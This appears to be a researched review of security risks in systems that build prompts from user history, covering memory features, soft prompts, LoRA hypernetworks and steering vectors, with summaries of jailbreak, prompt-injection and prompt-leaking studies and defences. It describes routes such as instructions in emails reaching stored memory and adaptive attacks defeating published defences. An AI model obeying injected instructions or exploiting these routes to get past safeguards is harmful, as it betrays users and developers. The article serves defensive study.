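# Security risks of systems that generate prompts from user input

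## How a system turns user input into a prompt

Many AI assistants adapt to each user. A common way is to generate new instructions for the underlying model from what the user has previously said or stored, and to place them before the next conversation. The component that generates these instructions is a prompt generator. Depending on the system, it produces ordinary text, a short sequence of numbers that the model takes in place of words, or a small change to the model's weights. The security question is whether this component allows attacks that fixed instructions would prevent.

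OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a tutorial for developers with an example run from January 2026, describes a travel assistant that keeps a profile of one customer (home city, airline status, preferred seat) and a list of short notes about his habits. When a session starts, code copies the profile and the six most recent notes into the system prompt, the block of instructions a developer places ahead of a conversation. The customer then asks the assistant to remember that he is vegetarian, and the model calls a function that saves the note "Vegetarian (prefers vegetarian meal options when traveling)." After the session ends, a second, smaller model merges the old and new notes, removing duplicates, dropping whatever concerned only this trip, and keeping the newer note where two conflict. The merged list goes into the system prompt for the next session, so the customer's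 remark, after two rounds of rewriting, becomes part of the assistant's instructions.

OpenAI lists malicious text among the ways this step can fail, and the description of the note-saving function includes a rule against notes that look like instructions. The rule depends on the model following it, because the function's code only trims spaces, tidies the keywords and stores whatever note the model passes to it. The system prompt also instructs the model to treat memories as defaults that the customer's latest message overrides. OpenAI says this is "not a security boundary".

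### Terms and notation

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is then represented by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the lists it receives with its weights, which are numbers set during training, and produces new lists called activations. The last layer produces a score for every token that might come next. Changing the input text, the embeddings, the activations or the weights can therefore change what the model writes, and researchers have built prompt generators that work at each of these points.

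The system prompt matters for security because developers train models to give it more weight than the user's messages. This lets a bank, for example, keep its assistant on the subject of banking when a customer asks for something else. A jailbreak is user input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A text-level jailbreak uses only words in the ordinary user message, such as a dangerous request presented as a scene from a novel. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user or developer hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model acts on them while working for somebody else.

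One formula covers all the designs below:

output = M(G(u), x)

Here M is the main model, x is the current message, G is the prompt generator and u is the material the generator reads. In the travel assistant, u is the profile together with the customer's earlier remarks. G includes every step between u and the system prompt: the note-saving step, the merging model and the code that prints the list. With a fixed prompt p, the formula becomes M(p, x), and a user can attack only through x. A generator adds a second input, u, that an attacker may be able to influence, possibly weeks before the conversation it affects.

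A route is the path by which an attacker's content reaches M, such as the user message, the memory, the generated prompt or the soft prompt. The reachable set of a generator G is the set of all outputs G(u) for inputs u that the attacker can supply. If G copies text unchanged, that set contains anything the attacker can type, up to a length limit. If G is a language model instructed to write one-sentence travel preferences, the set is presumably much smaller, though nobody can determine its size from the design. The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

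### Generators that produce text

The simplest G just copies text, as when the travel assistant's profile fields are inserted unchanged into the system prompt. OpenAI recommends not using a model for this step, since it could introduce errors.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank quickstart with Agent Development Kit* documents a version with a search step, in which the developer chooses between two tools. One looks up the user's memories at the start of every turn and includes them in the system instruction, Google's name for the system prompt. The other lets the model request memories when a query seems to need them, and returns them as the result of a tool call. The same user remark can therefore reach the model as part of its instructions or as retrieved data, depending on one line of the developer's code.

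Google's worked example is a voice agent in a car. The driver says that 71 degrees is comfortable, and the service stores this as a memory. In a later session the driver merely complains about the temperature, and the agent sets it to 71. When the driver adds that mornings should be warmer, the service rewrites the memory as a single sentence that the driver never said, combining preferences from two different conversations.

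Summarising designs go further in this direction. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory changed. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved facts during a conversation, relying on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which draws on past chats without any such request. In 2026, it rebuilt the memory system on a new version of that process. The process also revises stored memories, so an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a past one after the date has passed.

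Anthropic has moved Claude's memory the other way, from a single synthesis of the user's chats to a set of separate topics, according to its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In the older form, which the company still offers on Enterprise plans, the system updates the synthesis every 24 hours and supplies it to each new standalone conversation. In the newer form, Claude saves topics during the chat.

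At the far end of the range, a language model is given u and asked to write the whole system prompt. (Prompt optimisers, which repeatedly revise a prompt and keep the versions that score best, are similar, but they typically write one prompt for many users.) The designs differ mainly in how much of the user's wording they preserve. Copying preserves all of it, but a synthesis of a year of chats may preserve none, in which case an attacker can only influence the prompt through a paraphrase.

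### Generators that produce soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that the system feeds to M directly, without looking them up in the embedding table. The vectors take positions where token embeddings would normally go, but they need not match any token in the vocabulary. In prompt tuning, the original technique, engineers freeze M's weights and train only the soft prompt until M does well at some task. Every input to that task then gets the same vectors.

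*IDPG* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), short for instance-dependent prompt generation, replaces the fixed vectors with new ones that a small network, G, computes for each input. M first encodes the input sentence as a single vector of d numbers. The first layer of G reduces that vector to m numbers, and the second expands them into t vectors of d numbers each. The system joins these to the sentence, and M runs a second time to give its answer. G works from the same sentence that M has to classify, so u and x are the same in this design.

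The size of G follows from the two layers. The first layer has m outputs, each with d weights and one constant (a bias), which makes m(d+1) parameters. The second has td outputs, each with m weights and a bias, which makes td(m+1). Take d = 1,024, the vector length of RoBERTa-Large, the language model that Wu and colleagues used, with m = 16 and t = 5:

- first layer: 16 × 1,025 = 16,400
- second layer: 5 × 1,024 × 17 = 87,040
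- total: 103,440

RoBERTa-Large has 355 million parameters, so a generator with 103,440 parameters adds about 0.03%. (The value m = 16 is for illustration. Wu and colleagues set m to 256 in their single-layer version, which gives about 1.5 million parameters, and then cut that to 105,000 by building the large matrices out of small ones.) Of the 103,440 parameters, 5,120 are the biases of the second layer, which amount to an ordinary fixed soft prompt. If all the other parameters are zero, G returns the same five vectors for every input. The input sentence can affect the prompt only through the 16 numbers that the first layer passes to the second.

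The single-layer generator barely improved on a fixed soft prompt, averaging 89.1 points against 88.8 on ten language-understanding tasks. When Wu and colleagues inserted generated vectors at every layer of M, the average rose to 91.9 with 134,000 trainable parameters, compared with 92.2 for retraining the whole model.

Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues (2022), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models*, applied the same idea to a main model of 7 billion parameters and called it input-dependent prompt tuning. Their generator contains a frozen language model of about 110 million parameters, which reads the input. They trained about 25 million additional parameters to convert this model's output, whatever its length, into a fixed number of vectors. The best setting used 400 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so the generator computes about 1.6 million numbers for every input.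 With this generator, the frozen main model averaged 61.9 across a large suite of tasks, compared with 61.6 for an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same suite.

Both of these systems came out of a search for more efficient ways to adapt one model to many tasks, and neither involved personal history. But a network that maps a sentence to vectors can also map a user's history to vectors. Prompt compressors, which condense a long passage into a few vectors, use a similar mapping.

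### Generators that change weights or activations

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, or a small change to them. In the two systems below, the weight change is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ of M unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. This saves a lot of storage. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, while B and A hold 8,000 each if their shorter side, called the rank, is 8.

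*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Profile-to-PEFT, a system that produces such matrices from a user's history. The base model first summarizes the history. A search step adds the past items that best match the current query, two by default, and a frozen encoder turns the combined text into one vector. The system attaches a code identifying a layer and a part of that layer, and the hypernetwork outputs the A and B for that part. It does this for all the chosen parts in one batch, producing a complete LoRA for the user. Tan and colleagues report that their system is 33 times faster at deployment than earlier methods, which trained a separate LoRA for each person.

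Profile-to-PEFT, which personalises a model by changing its weights, was faster than adding text about the user to the prompt, but only slightly more accurate. On classification tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged an accuracy of 0.580, compared with 0.575 for the user's full history in the prompt, 0.565 for a written profile in the prompt and 0.505 for no personalisation. It took about 40 milliseconds per query, compared with 67 for the written profile and 462 for the full history. It still depends on text, because it starts from a summary that a language model writes.

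Speed and memory matter most on a phone, so *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into phases. Engineers train the hypernetwork once, away from the device, on data from many users, and distribute it to every phone. Once or at long intervals, the phone runs the hypernetwork on examples of its owner's queries and the responses the owner wanted, and stores the resulting LoRA. It attaches this LoRA to its built-in language model whenever the owner enters a query. Training relied partly on a teacher model that had the same user's examples in its prompt. The hypernetwork learns to output a LoRA that makes the language model answer roughly as it would with those examples in its prompt.

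The remaining design leaves M's weights unchanged and shifts its behaviour by adding a "steering vector" to its activations. *SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts from two existing ways to compute such a shift from a user's history. For the "style vector", M writes a neutral answer to each of the user's past queries. The system subtracts the activations for the neutral text from those for the user's real text and averages the differences over the whole history. Adding that average during later conversations pushes M towards the user's style. For the "influence vector", the system compares M's scores for the next token with and without the history in the prompt, then amplifies the difference. If the history raises a token's score from 2 to 3, a strength setting of 1 raises it to 4. This second method changes the output scores and not the internal activations, but *SteerX* classes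 both as steering.

SteerX adds a filter on u. For each token in a past text, it measures how much the rest of the user's history raises M's probability for that token. It keeps the tokens above a threshold, rewrites them as a fluent description of the user, and uses that description in place of the raw history. This removes stock phrases and keeps what is characteristic of the user, but an attacker's text can also be highly characteristic. Zhao and colleagues also mention PPlug, an earlier method that encodes a user's history as a soft prompt, which makes it a per-user successor to the vector designs of 2022.

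### What is in products

Companies' own pages document the text designs in commercial use. The vector and weight designs appear in research papers.

| Design | What M receives | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Stored profile and notes | Text in the system prompt | Developer tutorial (OpenAI) |
| Retrieved memories | Text in the system prompt, or a tool result | Developer product (Google Cloud) |
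| Memory from past chats | Remembered context, position unstated | ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) |
| Soft prompt from the input | Vectors in place of tokens | Papers (Wu and colleagues; Levine and colleagues) |
| LoRA from a user's history | A change to M's weights | Papers (Tan and colleagues; Augenstein and colleagues) |
| Vector from a user's history | A shift in activations or output scores | Paper (Zhao and colleagues) |

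The third row has an important gap. OpenAI and Anthropic explain what their consumer assistants remember and how users can change it, but neither company states whether the remembered material enters the system prompt or another part of the conversation. OpenAI's travel tutorial does not show where ChatGPT puts this material, because it describes a pattern for outside developers. Google Cloud's documentation does state where remembered material goes, but it covers a toolkit that other firms use to build their own agents.

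Of the research systems, the phone system by Augenstein and colleagues looks closest to deployment. Most of the team works at Google, and they note that Android AICore, a platform that gives apps access to a phone's built-in model, supports LoRAs. That does not establish that Google ships a system that generates personal LoRAs. Companies do not have to publish such details, so the absence of those details from public pages is fairly weak evidence about what runs inside a product.

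### Three attackers

The user writes x and, in most systems, a large part of u. A user who attacks the system usually wants an output that M's developer trained it to refuse, as in any jailbreak, and the generator gives them another way to try to get it. Some products let users change u quite directly. Claude's users can edit their stored topics or import memories from another company's assistant, and ChatGPT's users can correct their memory summary and leave instructions about which subjects it should raise. The effect is normally limited to the user's own account. Google Cloud, for example, stores every memory under a user ID and an application name, which keeps one user's memories out of another's prompt.

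How hard the user's task is depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, as a customer of an online service does. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's weights and gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. A phone that runs both G and M stores both sets of weights, so whether an attacker can get white-box access depends largely on how well the platform protects them. With either kind of access, the attacker may use an adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned against the particular system or defence. Testing a defence only against attacks built for other systems is therefore a weak test.

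A third-party attacker, who has no access to the user's account and cannot type x, must get text into u to harm the user. Whether that is possible depends on what the generator reads. The travel tutorial takes notes only from the customer's explicit messages, though OpenAI adds that more advanced agents would also draw on tool calls and full records of what the agent did. ChatGPT already reads more than messages. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, depending on plan and region. Anyone who knows the user's Gmail address can send an email to it, but only a test can show whether an instruction in that email would survive G's selection and rewriting.

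A supplier can tamper with the generator or its training data before anyone uses the system. In the process that Augenstein and colleagues describe, engineers build the hypernetwork once and every phone receives a copy, so a flaw planted at that stage reaches every phone. The main model can be sound even when the generator is compromised. Levine and colleagues trained their generator around a frozen model, and safety tests on that model alone would have revealed nothing about the generator. In a text design, the supplier could be the vendor of a memory library or an employee who can edit the instructions for the merging model. Users can also be suppliers. Tan and colleagues trained their hypernetwork on the histories of many users, and if a service did the same with its customers' data, each customer would supply a small part of the generator's training data.

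## The case that generated prompts add little new risk

Users and outsiders can attack a prompt generator only through the material it reads, which is usually text. People who consider generators a minor risk start from this limit. They argue that the generator restricts what an attacker can show the model, that attackers who can write text already have working jailbreaks, and that developers can even use a generator as a defence.

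### A limited choice of prompts

Let S(p, x) be the chance that an attack succeeds when the model receives prompt p and user message x. Someone who could write the prompt directly would choose from P, the set of all prompts the model accepts. An attacker who works through a generator can choose only from its reachable set, R. Every member of R is also in P, so for any message x:

max S(p, x) over p in R ≤ max S(p, x) over p in P

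An attacker who can only choose from the outputs a generator can produce can never do better than one who can choose any output of the same kind. This holds for text, soft prompts and weight changes, and it needs no assumptions about how the model works.

The limit can be severe. In Google Cloud's car example, the service condensed remarks from two conversations into one sentence about temperature. An attacker who wanted several paragraphs of instructions in the system prompt would have to get them through the same condensing step. In the earlier example of a small vector generator, everything the attacker types reaches the prompt through 16 numbers.

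Developers can also make R small on purpose. If the travel assistant stored the customer's seat preference as either "window" or "aisle", that field could add only two things to the system prompt, and an engineer could test both. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this approach. It reports attacks on 12 published defences but leaves out "plan-then-execute" designs, in which an agent decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text. Instructions hidden in the text cannot change a plan that already exists, so the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The paper also notes that such designs suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. A two-option form has a similar drawback, since it cannot record that a customer wants an aisle seat only on long flights.

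The inequality is sound, but it compares the generator with a system that lets attackers write the whole prompt, and few developers would build one. The comparison that matters is with a fixed prompt, p₀. Suppose the generator can also produce p₀, for instance when a new user has no history. Then R contains p₀, and the attacker's best result is at least as good as before:

S(p₀, x) ≤ max S(p, x) over p in R

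Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best attack succeeds 5% of the time against the fixed prompt and 90% of the time when the attacker writes the prompt. A generator whose worst reachable prompt allows 60% satisfies both inequalities, yet that is twelve times the rate for the fixed prompt. The outcome depends on whether R contains an unsafe prompt, and even a small set can contain one. The attacker may not need unusual words. Because the system prompt carries extra weight, a sentence that fails in the chat might succeed once the generator has moved it there.

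A related argument is that the generator adds an obstacle, because an attack has to survive rewriting by G and then still work on M. If one attempt in ten survives the rewriting and one in five of those works on the model, the attacker succeeds 2% of the time. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has an 87% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also design a single text to overcome both obstacles. Nasr and colleagues did this against Data Sentinel, a defence that uses a second model to check incoming text before the main model reads it. Their attack passed the check and switched the main model to the attacker's task, which it performed with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. However, a detector does not change the text it accepts, so this result may not carry over to a generator that rewrites everything.

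### Text attacks that already work

Suppose ordinary text jailbreaks succeed on a share p of harmful requests, and attacks through the generator succeed on a share q of the remainder. An attacker with both routes succeeds on

p + (1 − p)q

so the generator can add at most 1 − p. If text alone works on 95% of requests, even the worst generator adds only 5 percentage points. Whether generators matter therefore depends partly on how well models resist plain text.

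The best-known evidence for a high p is the rest of the study by Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Earlier tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. Those tests had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack software with small budgets, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence.

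All their methods repeatedly propose a text, score the system's response, and keep and revise what looks promising. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking language model gets five tries per session and 32 sessions per test case, and its weights change as it learns what scores well. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts and another model grades the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. They used a white-box gradient method against only one defence. More than 500 people also entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

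| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
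| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Separate detectors screen the text | Search | 90%, 94%, 90%, 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether text disrupts a hidden test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
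| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

The table cannot be used to rank the defences, because the results for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the detectors are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other rows involve different models and tasks. It does show that some defences add little work for the attacker. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 14 with Spotlighting.

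GPT-5 Mini held up better. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates. Human attackers were stronger than the search. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Yet most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 2% worked in each of the challenges with published results. A contest can therefore produce a success rate of 100% per scenario and below 2% per attempt, so readers need to know which rate a paper reports.

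The study has two limits as evidence about generators. Ten of the 12 defences were tested against prompt injection or a similar hijacking of the model's task. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against users trying to get forbidden answers, which is the case that p describes. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers large budgets to learn whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. A 98% success rate under those conditions doesn't establish that text is the easiest means of attack.

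### How far newer models resist

Several 2026 studies measured text jailbreaks on newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges find the answer harmful. The strongest attack was an adaptive tree search, which explores many versions of a request and develops the ones that get furthest. It succeeded in 8.52% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5. Fixed templates almost never worked on either model.

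On Fable 5.1, a later release, however, a single persuasive message with no feedback or revision succeeded in 7.63% of attempts, compared with 0.42% on Fable 5. Tree search succeeded in 8.75% of attempts on Fable 5.1, so an attacker gained little from the more elaborate method.

These rates are per attempt. If attempts were independent, a 5.02% rate would give a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. The real figure is probably lower, because some requests are much harder than others and retrying a hopeless one doesn't help. Even so, an attacker who keeps trying could succeed with more than 5% of harmful requests.

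A stricter measure is whether one technique works reliably across many requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol using either of two search strategies, and none for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For models where testers found no universal jailbreak, the leaderboard gives only a minimum cost of finding one, and the true cost could be far higher.

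*ADVERSA* (2026) suggests a different ranking, but on very little data. An attacking model held five conversations with each target and succeeded in two with Claude Opus 4.6, one with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with GPT-5.2. Two successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The attacking model also refused to write three of its attacks on Gemini, which may have made Gemini look more resistant than it is. The conversations do show that simple approaches still sometimes worked, such as presenting a request as graduate research, which succeeded in the first round against both Claude and Gemini.

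A jailbreak also has to produce a useful answer. If getting past the refusals made the model less competent, attackers would have a reason to look for a subtler route. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested this with 28 jailbreaks, five biology benchmarks and five Claude models. More capable models lost less of their ability, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Losses were still larger on tasks that require a lot of reasoning. These results support the view that a working text jailbreak already gives an attacker most of what they want. However, most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the classifiers that now screen requests and answers in deployed products, although the strongest attackers can get past them.

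The argument from existing jailbreaks therefore holds for only some models. An attacker with a reliable text jailbreak for Grok 4.5 has little reason to study the user's stored memory. Where text attacks rarely work, a generator can add more risk. If text attacks succeed 5% of the time (p) and attacks through the generator succeed 50% of the time (q, an invented figure), the combined success rate is 52.5%, and nearly all the risk comes from the generator. When a company improves its defences against user messages but leaves its generator untested, the generator accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

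### Using a generator as a defence

A generator can also make a model safer if its designers train or tune it for that purpose. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the embeddings of the user's message before the model gives its final answer. In this method, the generator reads the same message as the model and returns an altered version that nobody could type.

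The system first lets the model answer normally and sends the answer to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores it from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. The highest of these scores is Φ. If Φ is 0.1 or more, the system makes several copies of the message's embeddings, adds a little random noise to each, and scores the answers that result. It then estimates which direction increases harm:

g = average of [(Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ] × U

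X holds the message's embeddings, U is the random noise and μ sets its size. If the original answer scores 0.60 and a noisy copy scores 0.50, with μ = 0.05, the bracket equals −2, so g points away from that noise. The system moves the embeddings against g, towards the noise that lowered the score. It keeps the embeddings close to the originals and stops once the score falls below 0.1 or after ten rounds.

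Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark and 400 direct ones from HarmBench. The table gives the number of prompts whose answers the moderation service flagged, before and after TSA.

| Model | WildJailbreak (2,000) | HarmBench (400) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 |
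| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 |

Adjusting each prompt took roughly 8 to 29 seconds. On 210 harmless requests with suspicious wording, harm scores did not rise for any model.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because TSA's success is measured by the same moderation score that it reduces. For the four models with no flagged answers left, the worst remaining scores were between 0.096 and 0.100, as expected from a rule that stops once the score falls below 0.1. An independent judge might disagree with the moderation service about some of those answers. The requests also came from existing benchmarks, so they weren't designed to defeat TSA. An attacker who knew about TSA would look for harmful answers that score low, and Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges can be manipulated in this way.

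Saglam and Kalogerias also tried the method in reverse, to make answers more harmful, and it failed. They suggest that safety training surrounds a model's normal behaviour with a wide region in which it keeps refusing, so small random changes never reach a harmful answer. This is encouraging for designs that use soft prompts, but the attack was weak because it had no access to gradients and searched only near the original message. It is less reassuring that when the method succeeded in making answers less harmful, the altered embeddings still corresponded in every case to the user's original words. The model's behaviour changed even though a person reading the prompt would have seen no difference.

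#### Safety rules as weight changes

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a hypernetwork to turn written safety policies into a LoRA, the kind of small weight change described earlier. An encoder converts each policy into a vector, and a set of switches determines which vectors the hypernetwork can use to generate the LoRA. Pathmanathan and Huang trained the hypernetwork on example answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so that switching a policy on or off would change the model's reasoning about that policy's subject.

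With every policy on, the LoRA raised the share of safe answers on held-out harmful prompts from 70.8% to 90.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 80.0% to 97.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Putting the policies in the prompt as text gave 87.5% and 93.6%. For the larger model, the LoRA also cut average tokens per query from about 2,082 to 577.

These results show that a weight-generating network (a hypernetwork) can implement safety rules when someone trustworthy controls its input. In this system the deployer turns each policy on or off, and the user's words never reach the hypernetwork. There are also few enough settings to list, since n policies give 2ⁿ combinations, or 256 for eight policies. But switching off a policy generally made the model less safe on that subject, as intended. Some of the 256 combinations can therefore be unsafe, and the protection comes from controlling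 who chooses among them.

That control could weaken in a commercial service. Pathmanathan and Huang mention that users might need different policies depending on their age, location and personal preference. If a company set the switches from a profile that users fill in themselves, a teenager could remove a restriction without a jailbreak by entering a false birth date. The main experiments use labelled harmful prompts and do not include an attacker trying to influence the switches.

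#### Exposing what the user wants

*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these defences to the systems whose security is in question, because it copies the user's own words into the system prompt. It uses a small model trained to decide, word by word, which parts of a message express its real purpose. If a user wraps a request for help selling illegal goods in a long detective story, the model should discard the story and keep the request. *SecurityLingua* then puts the kept words in the system prompt as a statement of what the user wants, and leaves the original message unchanged.

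Li and colleagues tried four general-purpose jailbreak methods on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The defence cut the average success rate from 35% to 1%, while the next-best defence cut it to 4%. The success rate of random search, the most effective attack, fell from between 78% and 93% to between 3% and 5%. The defence added about 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens per message, and GPT-4 refused none of the ordinary test questions.

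The result suggests that moving a user's words into the system prompt can help the model recognise a harmful request. The evidence is limited because the models are old and none of the attacks targets the component that selects the words. That component learns from training data which words to keep, and an attacker could try to write a message whose kept words form a harmless request or, worse, an instruction. The defence would then put those words in the system prompt. How often this would work is unknown. RPO is a discouraging precedent, since it also adds protective text to the prompt, and Nasr and colleagues reached a 98% attack success rate once they adapted their attack to it.

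### Keeping the prompt secret

Soft prompts have a clearer advantage in stopping a model from revealing its instructions. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, found that more than 80% of 1,200 public applications disclosed their system prompts, although about half of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction to keep them private. In a separate experiment, they tested defences on three open models and had a language model rate how much of the prompt each answer revealed, from 1 to 10. Two defences that replaced the prompt's text with learned vectors scored 1.08 to 1.95, compared with 5.25 to 7.09 for those that added or rearranged text.

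The likely reason is that a model cannot easily recite text that it never received. But the vectors also lost some of the instructions' effect. Response quality was 3.98 to 5.34 out of 10, compared with 6.00 to 7.63 for the text defences. For a personalised system, these results suggest that storing a user's history as vectors could make it harder for an outsider to extract, but could also make the assistant less useful. The evidence is indirect, because the developers in these tests prepared one set of vectors per application in advance and did not compute them from what users wrote. A system that resists leaking may also still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, since an attacker can change a model's behaviour without reading its prompt.

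Yang and colleagues built their own defence, AREA, which keeps the written system prompt and adds a soft prompt to make the model pay more attention to the instruction not to reveal the system prompt. They separately tested AREA against adaptive attacks, which the main experiments on the three safety systems above did not include. Queries designed around AREA's mechanism scored no more than 1.34 on the leakage scale, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. A stronger test let the attacker select queries by comparing the answers with the real secret prompt, which an actual attacker would not have. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between the answers and the secret prompt reached about 0.67, roughly the level of the text defences, though the answers mostly paraphrased the prompt rather than repeating it word for word. Giving less priority to usability restored some of the protection.

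## The case that user content gains authority and persistence in a system prompt

People who consider prompt generators a serious risk make two claims about what happens to text after the generator has processed it. The first is that a sentence that moves from the chat into the higher-ranked system prompt may gain authority its author never had. The second is that text stored as a memory can persist and affect conversations weeks later, when the person who wrote it is no longer involved, whereas an ordinary jailbreak ends with the conversation.

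User text can gain authority and persistence separately. If an assistant stores the text as a memory and later receives it as a search result, the text persists but has little authority. If the assistant writes a system prompt from the user's first message and discards that prompt an hour later, the text has high authority for a short time. So far, researchers have shown persistence much more clearly than authority.

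### The instruction hierarchy

Researchers call the ranking that developers train into models the instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines it as a strict order of sources:

system prompt > user > conversation history > tool results

Each message has the authority level of its source. When two messages conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Tool results, which include emails and web pages, rank below user messages, so the model should follow the user's request over a conflicting instruction hidden in an email.

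The hierarchy ranks whole messages, so a memory that a generator pastes into the system prompt has the same rank as the developer's rules and outranks whatever the user types later. If the memory contradicts one of those rules, the hierarchy does not settle the conflict. A sentence ranking memories lower, like the one in OpenAI's travel tutorial, helps only if the model follows it.

Models cannot avoid the problem by treating memories only as information, not instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* notes that no message is inherently one or the other. In its example, an email is plain information in one context but in another implies a request to share project details, which the system prompt forbids. Most memories are similarly ambiguous. For example, "The user is vegetarian" is a fact, but the assistant stores it so that it can act on it.

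OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers not to put untrusted variables in developer messages. These messages carry the instructions of a company that builds on OpenAI's models, much as a system prompt does. They take precedence over user and assistant messages, so attackers gain the most from text placed there. The travel tutorial, however, puts notes taken from a customer's remarks into the system prompt. This is consistent with the guide only if the developer trusts both the customer and the model that writes the notes. That trust may be reasonable when customers can harm only their own accounts, but it is harder to defend when the notes come from emails or web pages.

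### How well models keep the ranking

The authority claim assumes that models give more weight to the system prompt. Most do on average, but the differences between models are large.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the system prompt set a rule and the user asked the model to break it, for example by saying a forbidden word. In the others, the user set a harmless task and a tool result contained an interfering instruction. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of the first kind and the user's request in 69.6% of the second. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

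An interfering instruction in a tool result succeeded about 30% of the time, while a rule in the system prompt prevailed about 85% of the time. The gap suggests that an attacker would gain a lot by moving text from a tool result to the system prompt, but it does not measure that gain, because the two groups contained different conflicts and the system prompt's rules came from a legitimate developer. Measuring the gain would require testing identical text in both positions.

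Some models give the system prompt no extra weight. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others an instruction's position made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, and its activations showed which instruction it would follow. Adding a steering vector to those activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% on four conflicts. It is unknown whether models behave the same way when safety is at stake.

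The position of user content in a prompt may also matter less than its wording. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which models responded more to signs of social authority, such as expertise, than to formal priority. If that holds more widely, a stored memory that the user is a doctor could influence the model wherever the system puts it.

Training can strengthen the instruction hierarchy considerably. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions and raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour on general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Even so, OpenAI says that getting models to recognise and resist prompt injections is a "hard, open problem".

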